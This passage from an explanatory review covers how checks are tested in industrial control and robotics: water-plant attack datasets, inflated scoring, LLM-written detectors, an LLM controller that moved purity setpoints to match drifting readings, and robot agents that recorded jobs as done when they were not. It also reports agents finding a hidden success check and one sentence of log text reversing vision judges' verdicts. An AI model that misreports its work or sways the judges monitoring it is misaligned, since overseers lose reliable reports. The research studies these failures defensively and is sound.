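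Faults 3, 9 and 15 cause barely more alarms than normal operation. In fault 3, the temperature of one feed jumps to a new value, and in fault 9 the same temperature fluctuates at random. No sensor measures this temperature. The feed carries little heat compared with the reaction, and the controllers compensate for most of the effect. In fault 15, the valve for the condenser's cooling water sticks, which makes little difference as long as the valve barely has to move.

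Such faults are hard to find, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fault 3 shifts the average of a reading by a fifth of its normal standard deviation. An alarm set at three standard deviations then goes off on 0.32% of readings instead of 0.27%. Averaging 225 independent readings would make the shift equal to three standard errors, but collecting them takes 11 hours at one reading every three minutes. Averaging doesn't help with fault 9, because its fluctuations cancel out. If they are also a fifth as large as the normal variation, they increase the standard deviation by only 2%, and confirming that would take over three weeks of readings.

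A learned detector may pick up fainter patterns than the standard method, but it still needs readings that differ from normal. Missing these faults may do little harm while the product stays within specification. The sticking valve is more worrying because it could fail to respond when the plant suddenly needs much more cooling.

### Real water and a simulated town

SWaT, short for Secure Water Treatment, is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that is widely used for these tests. It purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis. According to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), its data set records 51 signals from sensors, pumps and valves over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.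 The attacks put pumps and valves in the wrong state or made sensor readings differ from the water's actual state. Most had physical effects that were visible in the other readings.

BATADAL, the "Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms", began as a competition. It simulates a town's water network with seven tanks and eleven pumps, and records 43 signals every hour. Researchers get a year of normal data to build a detector, followed by two test periods with seven attacks each. Some attacks run a reserve pump or slow a pump down, and others make a controller act on the wrong tank level.

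These attacks were meant to test defences against intruders. For checking an AI controller, the cause of a wrong action matters less than its effect, because a pump that runs when it should be off moves the same amount of water whether an intruder or an AI started it.

Published counts of the attacks in SWaT differ. *Security in Process* (2019) lists 36, of which 26 affected one point in one stage. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 41 and reports that 18 had no observable effect on the process. Leaving out attacks with no physical effect is reasonable, because a physical check can't be expected to find them, but it also raises the score. Pinto and colleagues (2026) report that their learned detector found 24 of 26 "relevant" attacks, or 92%. The same 24 detections would be 67% of 36 attacks.

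### How scoring can inflate the results

Most studies score detectors moment by moment. Precision is the share of alarm time that falls within an attack, and recall is the share of attack time during which the alarm is on. The usual summary is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either number is low.

Many studies first apply "point adjustment", which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. The rationale is that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating. But this makes long attacks very easy to detect by luck, while false alarms still count only one moment at a time.

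Suppose a recording has 10,000 moments, including ten attacks of 100 moments each, and a useless detector flags 5% of all moments at random. On average it flags 50 attack moments and 450 normal ones, for an F1 of about 0.07. The chance that it flags at least one moment of a given attack is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

After point adjustment, it therefore gets credit for about 994 of the 1,000 attack moments. Its F1 rises to 0.81, although it uses no data from the plant.

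Point adjustment can change published results just as much. *SC-GAT*, which describes a neural network for finding attacks on SWaT, reports an F1 of 0.28 without point adjustment and 0.92 with it. The network may well detect when attacks begin, as the paper claims, but the higher score doesn't show how often an operator would have to respond to a false alarm. A clearer report would give the number of attacks found, the delay before each alarm and the number of false alarms per day.

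### Physical rules mined from data

Software can learn physical rules from a plant's normal records and raise an alarm when readings break one. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of rule in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*. One is the mass balance of a tank, whose water level should change in line with inflow minus outflow. The other links a pump or valve to its flow, since a running pump should pass about its usual flow and a stopped pump none. They developed the rules to screen data that several plants contribute to a shared detector, but also tested them on SWaT's attacks. Five rules caught 12 of 35 attacks by the researchers' own count, and nine caught 20.

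According to Nijsse and colleagues, a 2026 audit by Geumhwan Cho found that mined rules flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Some of their own results fall below that range and others above it, so coverage seems to depend heavily on the choice of rules. They counted an attack as caught if more than 1% of its data broke a rule, so an attack could count as caught even if the alarm was silent for most of it.

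Nijsse and colleagues attribute the missed attacks mainly to two causes. Some attacks affected parts of the plant that lacked the necessary meters, and others kept the readings within normal noise. *SRLR* (2025), which recovers control rules from plant data, has a similar gap. A false sensor reading that has no fixed relationship with any pump or valve breaks none of these rules, and a simple range limit catches it only if the value is extreme.

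False alarms are also a problem, because normal operation changes over time. Between SWaT's week of normal operation and its attack days, readings from the chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 times their earlier standard deviation. Nijsse and colleagues attribute this to used-up reagents and dirty probes. The drift and a numerical error in how the software scaled the signals limited their learned detector to an F1 score of 0.27. Leaving out the analysers and fixing the scaling raised the score to 0.76.

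So SWaT contains an unplanned sensor fault. A detector that reacted to the dirty probes was right about the sensors, but the scoring counted its alarms as false because no attack was under way. Leaving the analysers out makes sense for finding attacks, but it removes one of the most useful cases in the data for checking whether readings can be trusted.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes affected five detectors. They set each alarm limit to flag 1% of normal training data. On normal data from SWaT's attack days, four detectors exceeded their limits about 80% of the time. The fifth, GeCo, which derives equations of the process from normal data, exceeded its limit only 1.3% of the time.

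An obvious remedy is to keep updating the detector's model of normal operation. Shi and colleagues tested this on 15 combinations of detector and plant, refitting every hour on roughly the previous half day of data and pausing when there were many alarms. The average score barely changed, from 0.751 to 0.759, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The updates helped some detectors that were badly out of date, but they reduced GeCo's score on SWaT from 0.89 to 0.52, since refitting during a long attack can add the attack to the model of normal operation. Updating only where the residuals had been high for most of the recording raised the average to 0.809. However, deciding where to update required the whole recording, which a working plant wouldn't have in advance.

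### Checks written by a language model

Writing physical rules by hand takes an engineer's time at every plant. *InvarLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to help extract such rules. In *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a language-model agent wrote a complete detector for BATADAL.

The agent receives a description of the network and tools for testing ideas on normal data, but no examples of attacks. It proposes relations that should hold in normal operation, such as one between a pump's flow, its on/off status and the pressure on either side. For each relation, software fits the unknown constants and calculates a residual. The tools show the agent how often the residual would cause false alarms on data not used for fitting, and how strongly it reacts to small artificial errors. The agent revises its relations and submits between 4 and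 24 of them. The software scales each residual so that 1 marks the edge of its normal range, and takes the largest one as the detector's score. The finished detector runs without the language model. It is a list of about twenty formulas that an engineer can read, and each alarm points to the equipment in the formula that triggered it.

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, the detector's F1 on the test attacks was 0.878, without point adjustment. The best of six statistical and neural-network detectors, which used principal component analysis (PCA), scored 0.504. Both had a precision of about 0.9, so the difference came from recall, which was 0.874 for the agent's detector and 0.349 for the PCA detector. The table shows for how much of each attack the alarm was on.

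| Attacks | Physical effect | Principal component analysis | PIA with Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 11 | A reserve pump runs | 100% | 100% |
| 8, 9, 12 and 13 | Some readings no longer match the water | 17–30% | 82–99% |
| 14 | A controller acts on a wrong level for one tank | 23% | 19% |

The formulas did so much better on the middle group because the difference between two pressures on the same pipe varies much less than either pressure alone. A town's water pressure rises and falls with demand every day, so a moderate error in one reading looks normal. Suppose each pressure has a standard deviation of 5 metres of water over a day, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.3 metres. An error of 2 metres is then 0.4 standard deviations for the single reading and almost seven for the difference. Nearly every check missed Attack 14 because the recorded level of that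 tank stayed within its normal range. Even PIA flagged it only around one brief change.

Access to data mattered more than the description of the plant. Opus's F1 fell by 0.28 when it had to write its formulas without testing them, but it still scored 0.858 when it got anonymous signals and almost no description. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher with anonymous signals (0.842) than with the full description (0.731). The description did help Opus name the affected equipment.

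Using a language model as the detector has worked less well. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a test on SWaT in which such a detector gave almost constant alerts. In PIA, by contrast, the model writes the arithmetic once and ordinary software carries it out.

PIA's results come from a simulated network, whose data follow the simulator's equations more closely than real readings follow textbook equations. Dirty probes like those at SWaT would presumably loosen the fitted relations or cause false alarms. PIA did better than general-purpose statistical methods, but the comparison did not include a detector that an engineer wrote by hand for the same network.

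### A language model in charge of a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a language model in charge of a simulated plant, whereas in the water tests the AI was part of the check. The plant is a column that separates two liquids by boiling. The product at the top should be 99% lighter liquid, and the product at the bottom 1%. Every five minutes the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose purity setpoints, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows to reach them. Rosenthal compared this arrangement with the conventional controller alone, at 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition.

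The measure was the total deviation from the two purity specifications over time, so lower is better. These are the values that 95% of the runs stayed below:

| Task | Conventional controller | With the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the specification from a distant starting point | 162 | 59 |
| Hold the specification when the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model cut the deviation by almost two thirds when the column had to reach a new target, but made it ten times larger when the column only had to recover from a disturbance. The improvement on new targets may also depend on the model. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs towards a new target reached the end. Both models did poorly on disturbances.

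Part of the problem with disturbances was that the language model sometimes gave up the specification. At one operating point, it did this in six of ten runs after the feed increased, proposing the purity that the column had drifted to as the new target. In one case, the light liquid in the bottom product was heading for 69%, when it should have been 1%. A one-line clarification of the prompt reduced the failures to none in ten. In the failed runs, a check that compared readings with setpoints would have found little wrong, because the setpoints had moved to match the readings. A useful check has to compare the readings with a specification that the AI controller can't change.

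Rosenthal also tested a safety gate. Before each new setpoint took effect, software copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked the result against nine limits. If the forecast crossed a limit, the gate blocked the new setpoint and kept the last one it had accepted. At the operating point with the drifting targets, the gate reduced the deviation in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77.

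But the gate let the drift begin, because each early proposal was harmless over the next 30 minutes and the gate didn't simulate the series of later proposals that created the danger. By the time it intervened, the last accepted setpoint had moved away from the specification. In one run, the gate then blocked the model's attempt to return because the forecast showed an impossible negative flow.

In a larger test, 534 of the gate's 590 blocks occurred because the 99% purity specification was also a safety limit, and ordinary control settled very slightly above it. At one operating point, the gate rejected the specification itself, so all 50 runs ended at the first step. Still, 318 of the 590 blocks were useful because they replaced an off-specification target with the correct one. Another 221 had no effect because the gate blocked the specification and then restored it.

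The gate's formal score shows another weakness of tests with known answers. The gate intercepted 100% of unsafe proposals, but a proposal counted as unsafe only if the gate's own forecast crossed a limit. Rosenthal points out that this definition guarantees the 100% score and that the harmful early proposals don't count as misses.

### Forecast before the action, measurement after it

A forecast like the gate's can prevent damage, which a later reading can't, but it is only a calculation of what should happen. For the hot-water tank with the burnt-out relay, a forecast made at midnight would predict 60 °C by morning, which would be right if the heater worked. Only a morning reading would show that the water was still cold.

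Rosenthal's gate also used unusually good information, because it forecast the column with an exact copy of the simulator, starting from the exact state. At a real column, the software would have to estimate the state from readings, so a biased sensor would distort the forecast from the start. The model of the column would also be imperfect. Even in the simulation, the forecast held the feed constant, so it did not account for a change five minutes later.

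Plants can use both kinds of evidence by storing the forecast and comparing it with later readings, as an observer does in control theory. If the difference between them, called the residual, is large after an approved action, the controller should not automatically continue with its next step.

A simulator can also supply the measurement after an action, but then the result applies only to the simulated plant. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to move the control rods of a simulated nuclear reactor in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*. They judged each action by the power the reactor reached, instead of by the action's resemblance to an example. With 100,000 training examples, 92% of the attempts ended within 1% of the target power, compared with 6% for 1,000 examples. The tests did not cover sensor faults, so they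 do not show how the model would respond to a wrong reading.

### Control programs that looked right

Factories run much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and set outputs many times a second. Language models can write PLC programs. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, judged such programs on whether they compiled, whether their text contained the required elements, and whether they produced the right outputs when run. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four ways of generating the programs, across 65 tasks and seven language models. SemaPLC is the researchers' own system, which runs a program on test inputs and repairs it before delivery.

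| System | Compiles | Text looks right | Outputs are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM4PLC | 58.7 | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5 | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2 | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 89.4 | 81.6 | 52.2 |

Of the three older systems, LLM4PLC scored best on its text and worst on its outputs. In one task, a refinery controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when a flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. An early version of SemaPLC's program compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The error appeared only when the software ran the program with a low flow as input. The model then corrected it.

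More testing can make the programs look worse at first. In one experiment, as Tu and colleagues added their checks one at a time, the share of tests with correct outputs rose from 23% to 54%, but the share with wrong values also rose, from 2% to 24%. Before that, many programs had not run or had not produced the required output, so nobody could tell whether their values were right.

These tests compare a program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program, so they check only the command, the first of the five stages from command to outcome. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, connected the programs to a simulated plant and checked what happened to the machines and workpieces. In their example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than usual, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands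 are in the right order, but the program never checks a sensor to see whether the gripper is holding anything.

PLCWorld has 100 tasks, each run under several conditions, such as different response times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, which involve a single function, but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues checked each program's format and its connections to sensors and machines before running it. Even when GPT-5.5's programs passed these checks, 37% of the cases ended in failure or broke a safety rule.

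Writing more checks didn't reliably help when the same system wrote both the program and the checks. In one task, a machine had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. A program from Agents4PLC waited for the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before letting go, but the receiver could confirm only after the machine let go. Agents4PLC's own tests contained the same error, so the program passed them and then waited forever.

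Kim and colleagues also tested their judge by writing 542 programs with deliberate mistakes, and it caught the intended mistake in every one. It also accepted 72 correct programs that solved tasks differently from the reference solution. This is good evidence that the judge applies its rules correctly, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the simulated plant behaves like real equipment. The simulator leaves out contact forces, so it wouldn't show a part slipping from a weak grip. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to a real machine.

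### From planted faults to unplanned ones

If a check misses a fault that experimenters introduced on purpose, that is strong evidence of a blind spot, because they know the fault was there. Catching such a fault is weaker evidence that the check will catch the faults that occur in a working plant.

One reason is that there are few planted faults. In four of its five sessions, Opus wrote a detector that found all seven of BATADAL's test attacks. Even if the seven were a random sample of similar attacks, finding all of them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The seven attacks can't be used to estimate the detection rate for different kinds of fault, such as a slowly clogging pipe.

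Planted faults are also far more frequent than real ones. On SWaT's four attack days, which include 36 attacks, a check that catches 90% of faults and gives one false alarm a day would produce about 32 correct alarms and 4 false ones. At a plant with four real faults a year, it would produce about 4 correct alarms and 365 false ones over the year. Operators are likely to start ignoring alarms if only one in a hundred is genuine.

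Experience with one plant may not help much at another. Rosenthal had planned to add a detector trained on the Tennessee Eastman plant to the distillation column, but found no satisfactory way to match that plant's 52 signals to the column's state and dropped the idea. General physical laws transfer more easily, though an engineer or a program still has to fit them to each plant's pipes, tanks and sensors.

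The choice of faults matters most. Experimenters can introduce only the faults they think of, and they usually make each one start at a definite time while the rest of the plant stays healthy. Real faults can develop over months, overlap or begin before anyone records "normal" data. The dirty probes at SWaT, which had some of these features, caused much of the trouble for the detectors but weren't on the list of faults.

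## Robot experiments comparing reported success with physical success

People introduced most of the faults in the plant tests, but in robot experiments, language-model agents have themselves recorded a job as done when it was not. Researchers count these false successes by comparing the agent's record with the state of the machine or workpiece.

### Five screws on a battery cover

Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, built a robot that takes apart electric-car batteries for recycling. Their test battery weighs about 450 kilograms and operates at 800 volts, although they discharged it first. Taking it apart by hand took 130 minutes of labour, 98 of them on screws, nuts and other fasteners. The robot, an arm on an overhead rail, presses a motorised nut-runner onto each screw.

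Allen and colleagues told a language-model agent to remove all the remaining parts from the top cover. An inventory file listed 68 parts, five of them marked as not yet removed. The agent had to find those five entries, make the robot unscrew the parts and then update the file. They ran this task on the real robot with three models and two interfaces, ten times for each combination. With the first interface, the agent had to find the right command among dozens of services that the robot's software offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. With the second, it had a ready-made tool for removing parts. Both interfaces had the same functions for reading and changing the inventory.

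| Model | Failures when searching for the command | What went wrong | Failures with the ready-made tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 7 of 10 | Recorded five removals after making one or none | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 of 10 | Recorded five removals after making none | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 10 | Removed all five screws but recorded none | 0 of 10 |

With the first interface, 13 of 30 trials failed, and 11 of those were false successes. In the other two, the robot did the work but it was recorded as not done, which wastes time because somebody will send the robot back to empty holes. A false success is more dangerous on a high-voltage battery, because the next worker or robot may act as if the cover were loose.

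The agents made similar mistakes on a much simpler job, moving the robot 20 centimetres forward or backward. Seven of 60 trials failed with the first interface, while all 60 succeeded with the ready-made tool. In the failed trials, the model typically concluded that it had finished, sometimes without having sent the robot any command.

Allen and colleagues credit the tools' "verified postconditions", meaning that the inventory changes only after the tool has confirmed the physical removal. Chance can't explain the difference between 13 failures and none, but they acknowledge that the interfaces also differed in how many commands the agent could choose from. With the ready-made tool, the robot removed every screw, so these trials don't show whether the inventory would have been correct if a screw had stayed in. Screws will sometimes stay in during regular use. In separate tests, the robot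 removed 97% of fasteners when a person had taught it their positions, 83% when it corrected its aim by camera and 57% when it relied on one earlier scan. If "confirmed" means only that the unscrewing routine finished, the inventory would still list a stuck screw as removed.

A sensor reading would provide physical confirmation. Allen and colleagues propose measuring the nut-runner's motor current, which their control board can already do, to detect whether it has engaged the screw, and retrying if it hasn't. The arm's height would be a useful second reading, since the arm keeps a constant downward force on the screw and rises as the screw comes out. If the arm doesn't rise, high current would suggest a stuck screw, while a nut-runner that spins freely has probably missed the screw.

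Checking elapsed time alone would have exposed some of the false records. With taught positions, the robot needed 24 minutes for the whole cover, or about 21 seconds per fastener, so it can't have removed five in a few seconds. Trials in which the agent skipped the physical work finished sooner than successful ones.

### Newer agents make the same claim

The three models in the battery test are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but stronger ones also report success too readily. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two widely used coding agents on robot tasks. Claude Code ended 82% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex 71%. *RoboARCade* (2026) examined the episodes that an agent ended because it considered the task complete, and found that between 33% and 63% were unsolved, depending on the model and on how it received its observations. Agents rarely said that they couldn't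 do the task. They did so in one to six episodes for each combination of model and interface.

The agents often had enough evidence to recognise that their claims were false. In *RUIBench*, a judge given only the final images, which the agents had also received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

Checking each movement separately helped only a little. *RUIBench* describes automatic checks, based on the robot's own state and camera measurements, that agreed with human labels on 97% of grasps and 80% of placements. The agent claimed completion in 87.5% of failed attempts, which fell to 81.2% when failed movements were reported to it. Automatic retries reduced the figure to 75.0%, but the robot solved no more tasks. A robot can grasp and place a cup correctly but still fail the task if it chose the wrong cup.

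An outside check seems to help more, at least in software. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports false success in 44% to 52% of cases where a software agent worked alone, against 3% where an independent process could verify its actions. The two groups of cases involved different kinds of task, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Fewer comparisons exist for physical work. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 64 benchmarks and found only three that explicitly tested whether an agent could verify an outcome.

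### How well judges read pictures

Most robot laboratories can't inspect every attempt by hand, so many use a vision-language model to judge success. The model receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and returns "success" or "failure". *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of which used real robots. It compared their verdicts with the labels that each collection's makers had assigned. About three quarters of the failures were accidental rather than deliberate.

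The score was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised).

The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing, even if most attempts succeed. Judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

The usefulness of a 0.77 score depends on how often the robot succeeds. If the robot succeeds half the time and the judge accepts failures as often as it rejects successes, 23% of the attempts the judge accepts are failures, compared with 50% if nobody checked. On a collection of assembly tasks with many small, tight-fitting parts, the average judge scored 0.52 and none scored above 0.60. Under the same assumptions, 40% of the attempts accepted by a judge scoring 0.60 would be failures.

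Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of evidence each task requires. Judges do well when an object has visibly moved or stayed where it was, and poorly when success depends on contact, as when a peg stops just short of being fully inserted. The difference between success and failure may then cover only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best judge's average from 0.773 to 0.797, but its assembly score only reached 0.591, up from 0.567. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.55 on assembly. Letting models reason for longer didn't help either, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning than correct ones.

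Newer, more capable models will probably do better where the evidence is visible, but they can't detect a contact that the camera didn't record. The labels also limit what such a test can show. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the samples and replaced any with wrong or ambiguous labels, but the uninspected samples may still have such labels.

Other judges have scored higher, usually in settings similar to their training data. Li and colleagues describe RoboJev-27B, which a developer trained on more than 50,000 recorded episodes. It reached a balanced accuracy of 95% on new recordings of one arm in a setting that also appeared in its training data. On robots and laboratories outside that data, it did slightly worse than the general model it was built from. Bearing-fault detectors similarly lost accuracy on bearings outside their training data.

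### Errors in one direction

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a system that automatically runs a separate evaluator after every robot action, so the controller can't skip the check. The evaluator returns a verdict on whether the action succeeded, the evidence for it and, after a failure, a reason, such as an object that slipped out of the gripper. The controller then chooses the next step.

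Thea's evaluator agreed with the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, according to Li and colleagues. All six errors were false successes, so its reports of failure were more reliable than its reports of success. It marked 6.7% of the failed actions and 13.3% of the unfinished ones as successful. These percentages fit an even split of 30 successful, 30 failed and 30 unfinished checkpoints. If that was the split, six of the evaluator's 36 reports of success were wrong.

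Other judges also tend to accept failures. Li and colleagues found that the evaluator in RoboTwin 2.0, a system that generates training data for robots, passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Navasardyan and colleagues examined the reasoning of one strong model and found that it tended to interpret ambiguous images as success. This bias makes a vision judge poorly suited to checking an agent that already reports success too often, because both err in the same direction.

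The errors can also accumulate. In SEAR, a simulated benchmark described by Li and colleagues, one agent had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Each report ended the attempt, and the agent stored the result in its memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

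### Gathering more evidence before deciding

A judge can't report what no sensor recorded, so it may need a new observation. *Fly-by-Code* (Lee, Seo et al., 2026) tested this with flying robots that have an arm. These robots can carry only a few sensors, and their cameras often point away from the object they have just put down. For each task, a language-model agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote a program, ran it in a simulator, and then either declared the task complete or revised the program, up to ten times.

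The agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it received the program's log and the final camera image. In the second, it also received a record of every step, with pictures. In the third, called active feedback, it could write a second program to gather missing evidence before deciding, either by moving the camera to a better viewpoint or by testing something by touch. The simulator recorded the task score before the diagnosis, so the diagnosis couldn't improve it.

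Each condition had 60 trials, ten on each of six tasks.

| Evidence | Correct completion claims | False completion claims | No claim | Share of unsuccessful trials with a false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log and final image | 19 | 25 | 16 | 61% |
| Also a record of every step | 29 | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| Active feedback | 45 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The last column adjusts for robots with more successes having fewer chances to make a false claim. The detailed record helped the agent write better programs, but when it failed, it still claimed success just as often. With active feedback, the agent wrote better programs and claimed success less often when it failed. The 33% comes from only 15 unsuccessful trials, so the true figure is uncertain.

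In one trial, the task was to put a hammer and a wrench in different places, and the program reported that it had placed both. The agent then flew the camera over the destinations and the floor around them, found both tools near floor level and rejected the report. Without this check, the agent might have mistaken an empty gripper for proof of delivery, because the gripper looks the same whether the tool is in the basket or on the floor.

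The agent learned things by touch that it couldn't learn from a picture. In a transport task, the robot had an undisclosed weight limit. A test lift showed that it couldn't carry a 1.2-kilogram basket, so the agent regrouped the load and carried 1.1 kilograms. In another task, the agent pushed a box at several points and measured how it turned.

Lee and colleagues also let agents search the complete videos and logs freely, but this was usually a poor substitute for active feedback. On a task with a cabinet, these agents succeeded in at most half as many trials as agents with active feedback. The diagnosis took place only in simulation, where an accidental knock does no damage. The finished programs then completed seven of ten trials on a real flying robot, without this diagnostic step. Repeated test pushes on real equipment take time and can damage it, and a biased camera or an unreachable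 viewpoint would still leave the agent unable to tell what had happened.

### One sentence in the log

The judge may also receive the controller's own account of what it did. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, measured how this account affects the judge's verdicts. They used short clips in which a robot was getting either closer to its goal or further away, showed three models up to 12 frames from each clip, and asked which it was.

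A judge might get the answer right by relying on something irrelevant, such as the length of the clip, so the researchers also showed the frames in reverse. They kept a clip of a robot moving further from completing its task only if the judge gave the right answer when the frames ran forwards and the opposite answer when they ran backwards. They then added one sentence of log text, either a claim that the robot was making progress or, as a control, a description of how the software had recorded the frames.

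| Judge | Clips | Wrong verdicts with the progress sentence | Wrong verdicts with the neutral sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 |

The false sentence therefore reversed correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than the neutral one. Some of the other changes were noise, since asking again changed five or six verdicts per judge. On the 56 clips that all three judges had read correctly in both directions, the effect on Gemini almost disappeared. Telling the judges that the robot was losing ground had an even larger effect on clips of real progress, by 13 to 56 points.

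Specific claims of completion could be more persuasive. Another model wrote eight such claims for each task, and the researchers picked the first that changed the judge's answer, then repeated the query to confirm the change. The selected claims reversed 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts, while unrelated log lines chosen the same way reversed 7. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini. In one clip, a robot had to pass a pen from its left hand to its right and put it on a plate. Given only the pictures, Qwen correctly judged that the right hand never grasped the pen. When the researchers added a log line reporting the transfer as confirmed, Qwen changed its verdict and cited the log.

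Adding a warning that the log might be wrong cut GPT-6.1 Sol's reversals from 32 to 1, but it also made Gemini and Qwen gain less from correct logs. Zhao and Yang recommend withholding the log whenever the question is about what the pictures show. Their tests used synthetic logs, not logs from working robots. Of the robot judges they cite, only one receives text beyond the instruction, and that text describes the simulator's state. It is therefore unknown how often working systems have this problem.

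More generally, a judge that sees the controller's account may copy its claim. The judge would then agree with the controller on good and bad attempts alike, so its verdict would add nothing. It is better for the judge to give its verdict from the observations first and for software to compare that verdict with the claim afterwards. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) takes a weaker precaution. It lets the judge read a transcript but instructs it not to count a command or an agent's claim as visual proof, and it allows the verdict "unverifiable".

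The controller should have no access to the system that judges whether it succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends this separation, citing a study in which agents found a hidden success check within a single session. It also recommends publishing how often agents falsely claim to have completed a task.

Sometimes the controller's report is the only evidence available. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks, includes instructions for an agent that plans the work while other software carries out the movements. The agent should trust the camera image over the report if the destination is open, such as a plate, but trust the report if the destination hides what goes into it, such as a bin or a deep pot. That is reasonable with only a camera, but a false report of success could go undetected for any object placed in such a container.

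### What a false alarm costs

A stricter judge would catch more false successes but also stop more good work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RESCUE* when this trade-off is worthwhile for monitors that watch a robot during a task. In their main model, an alarm stops the robot, somebody resets the scene and the robot starts again. An alarm saves time when the attempt was going to fail, but a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt to a task the robot would have completed.

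Let p be the share of attempts that fail. For a monitor that recognises every failure at once, the false-alarm rate at which savings and costs are equal is roughly

p / (1 − p) × (time saved per failure) / (cost per false alarm).

In one of their simulated tests, 13.7% of attempts failed, so p / (1 − p) is 0.159. The researchers counted a reset as ten times the cost of a typical successful attempt, which took 97 steps. A failed attempt ran for 220 steps, worth 0.227 resets. A false alarm cost one reset plus about 0.297 for completing the task afresh. The limit is therefore

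0.159 × 0.227 / 1.297 ≈ 2.8%.

The limit on false alarms was between 2.0% and 3.3% of good attempts for the two robot policies tested, depending on when the false alarms occurred. The limit is lower for real monitors, because they miss some failures and recognise others late. One monitor, which watched for a lack of movement, caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133, when more than half the time had gone. Its limit was only 1.0%. The researchers had set it to give false alarms on 5% of good attempts, but on new attempts it gave 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. A newer monitor, in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), kept its false alarms near 10% in simulation. That rate may be acceptable elsewhere, but it would be far above the limits here.

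The result depends heavily on how serious a failure is. In these tests, every failure occurred because the robot ran out of time, and there were no broken parts or injuries. If stopping a failing attempt also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the same calculation would allow false alarms on about 15% of good attempts. On a high-voltage battery, the damage could be far greater.

The response to an alarm also matters. Triggering a short recovery movement instead of a full reset cut the overhead by a factor of between 3 and 13, although none of the monitors was clearly better than having no monitor in the main tests. For one policy, 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. That number rose to 34 when the robot could either continue or use the recovery movement. After a check at the end of a task, an even simpler response can be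 to look again. If the nut-runner's current suggests a stuck screw, a second try takes about 20 seconds.

### Cheap verdicts and trustworthy ones

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and compared their availability and credibility. Availability covers the resources a verdict requires, how early it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can infer about the task from a high score. The survey found that more available methods tended to be less credible.

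| Source of the verdict | Availability | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | Low, because each verdict takes effort | Closest to what people wanted, though people disagree |
| A written rule | High once the necessary measurements exist | High if the rule and the measurements fit the task |
| A trained model | High, with verdicts throughout the task | Depends on how well the model copes with new situations |
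| Signals inside the robot's own policy, such as its uncertainty | Highest, at almost no extra cost | Indirect, because they describe the policy and not the task |

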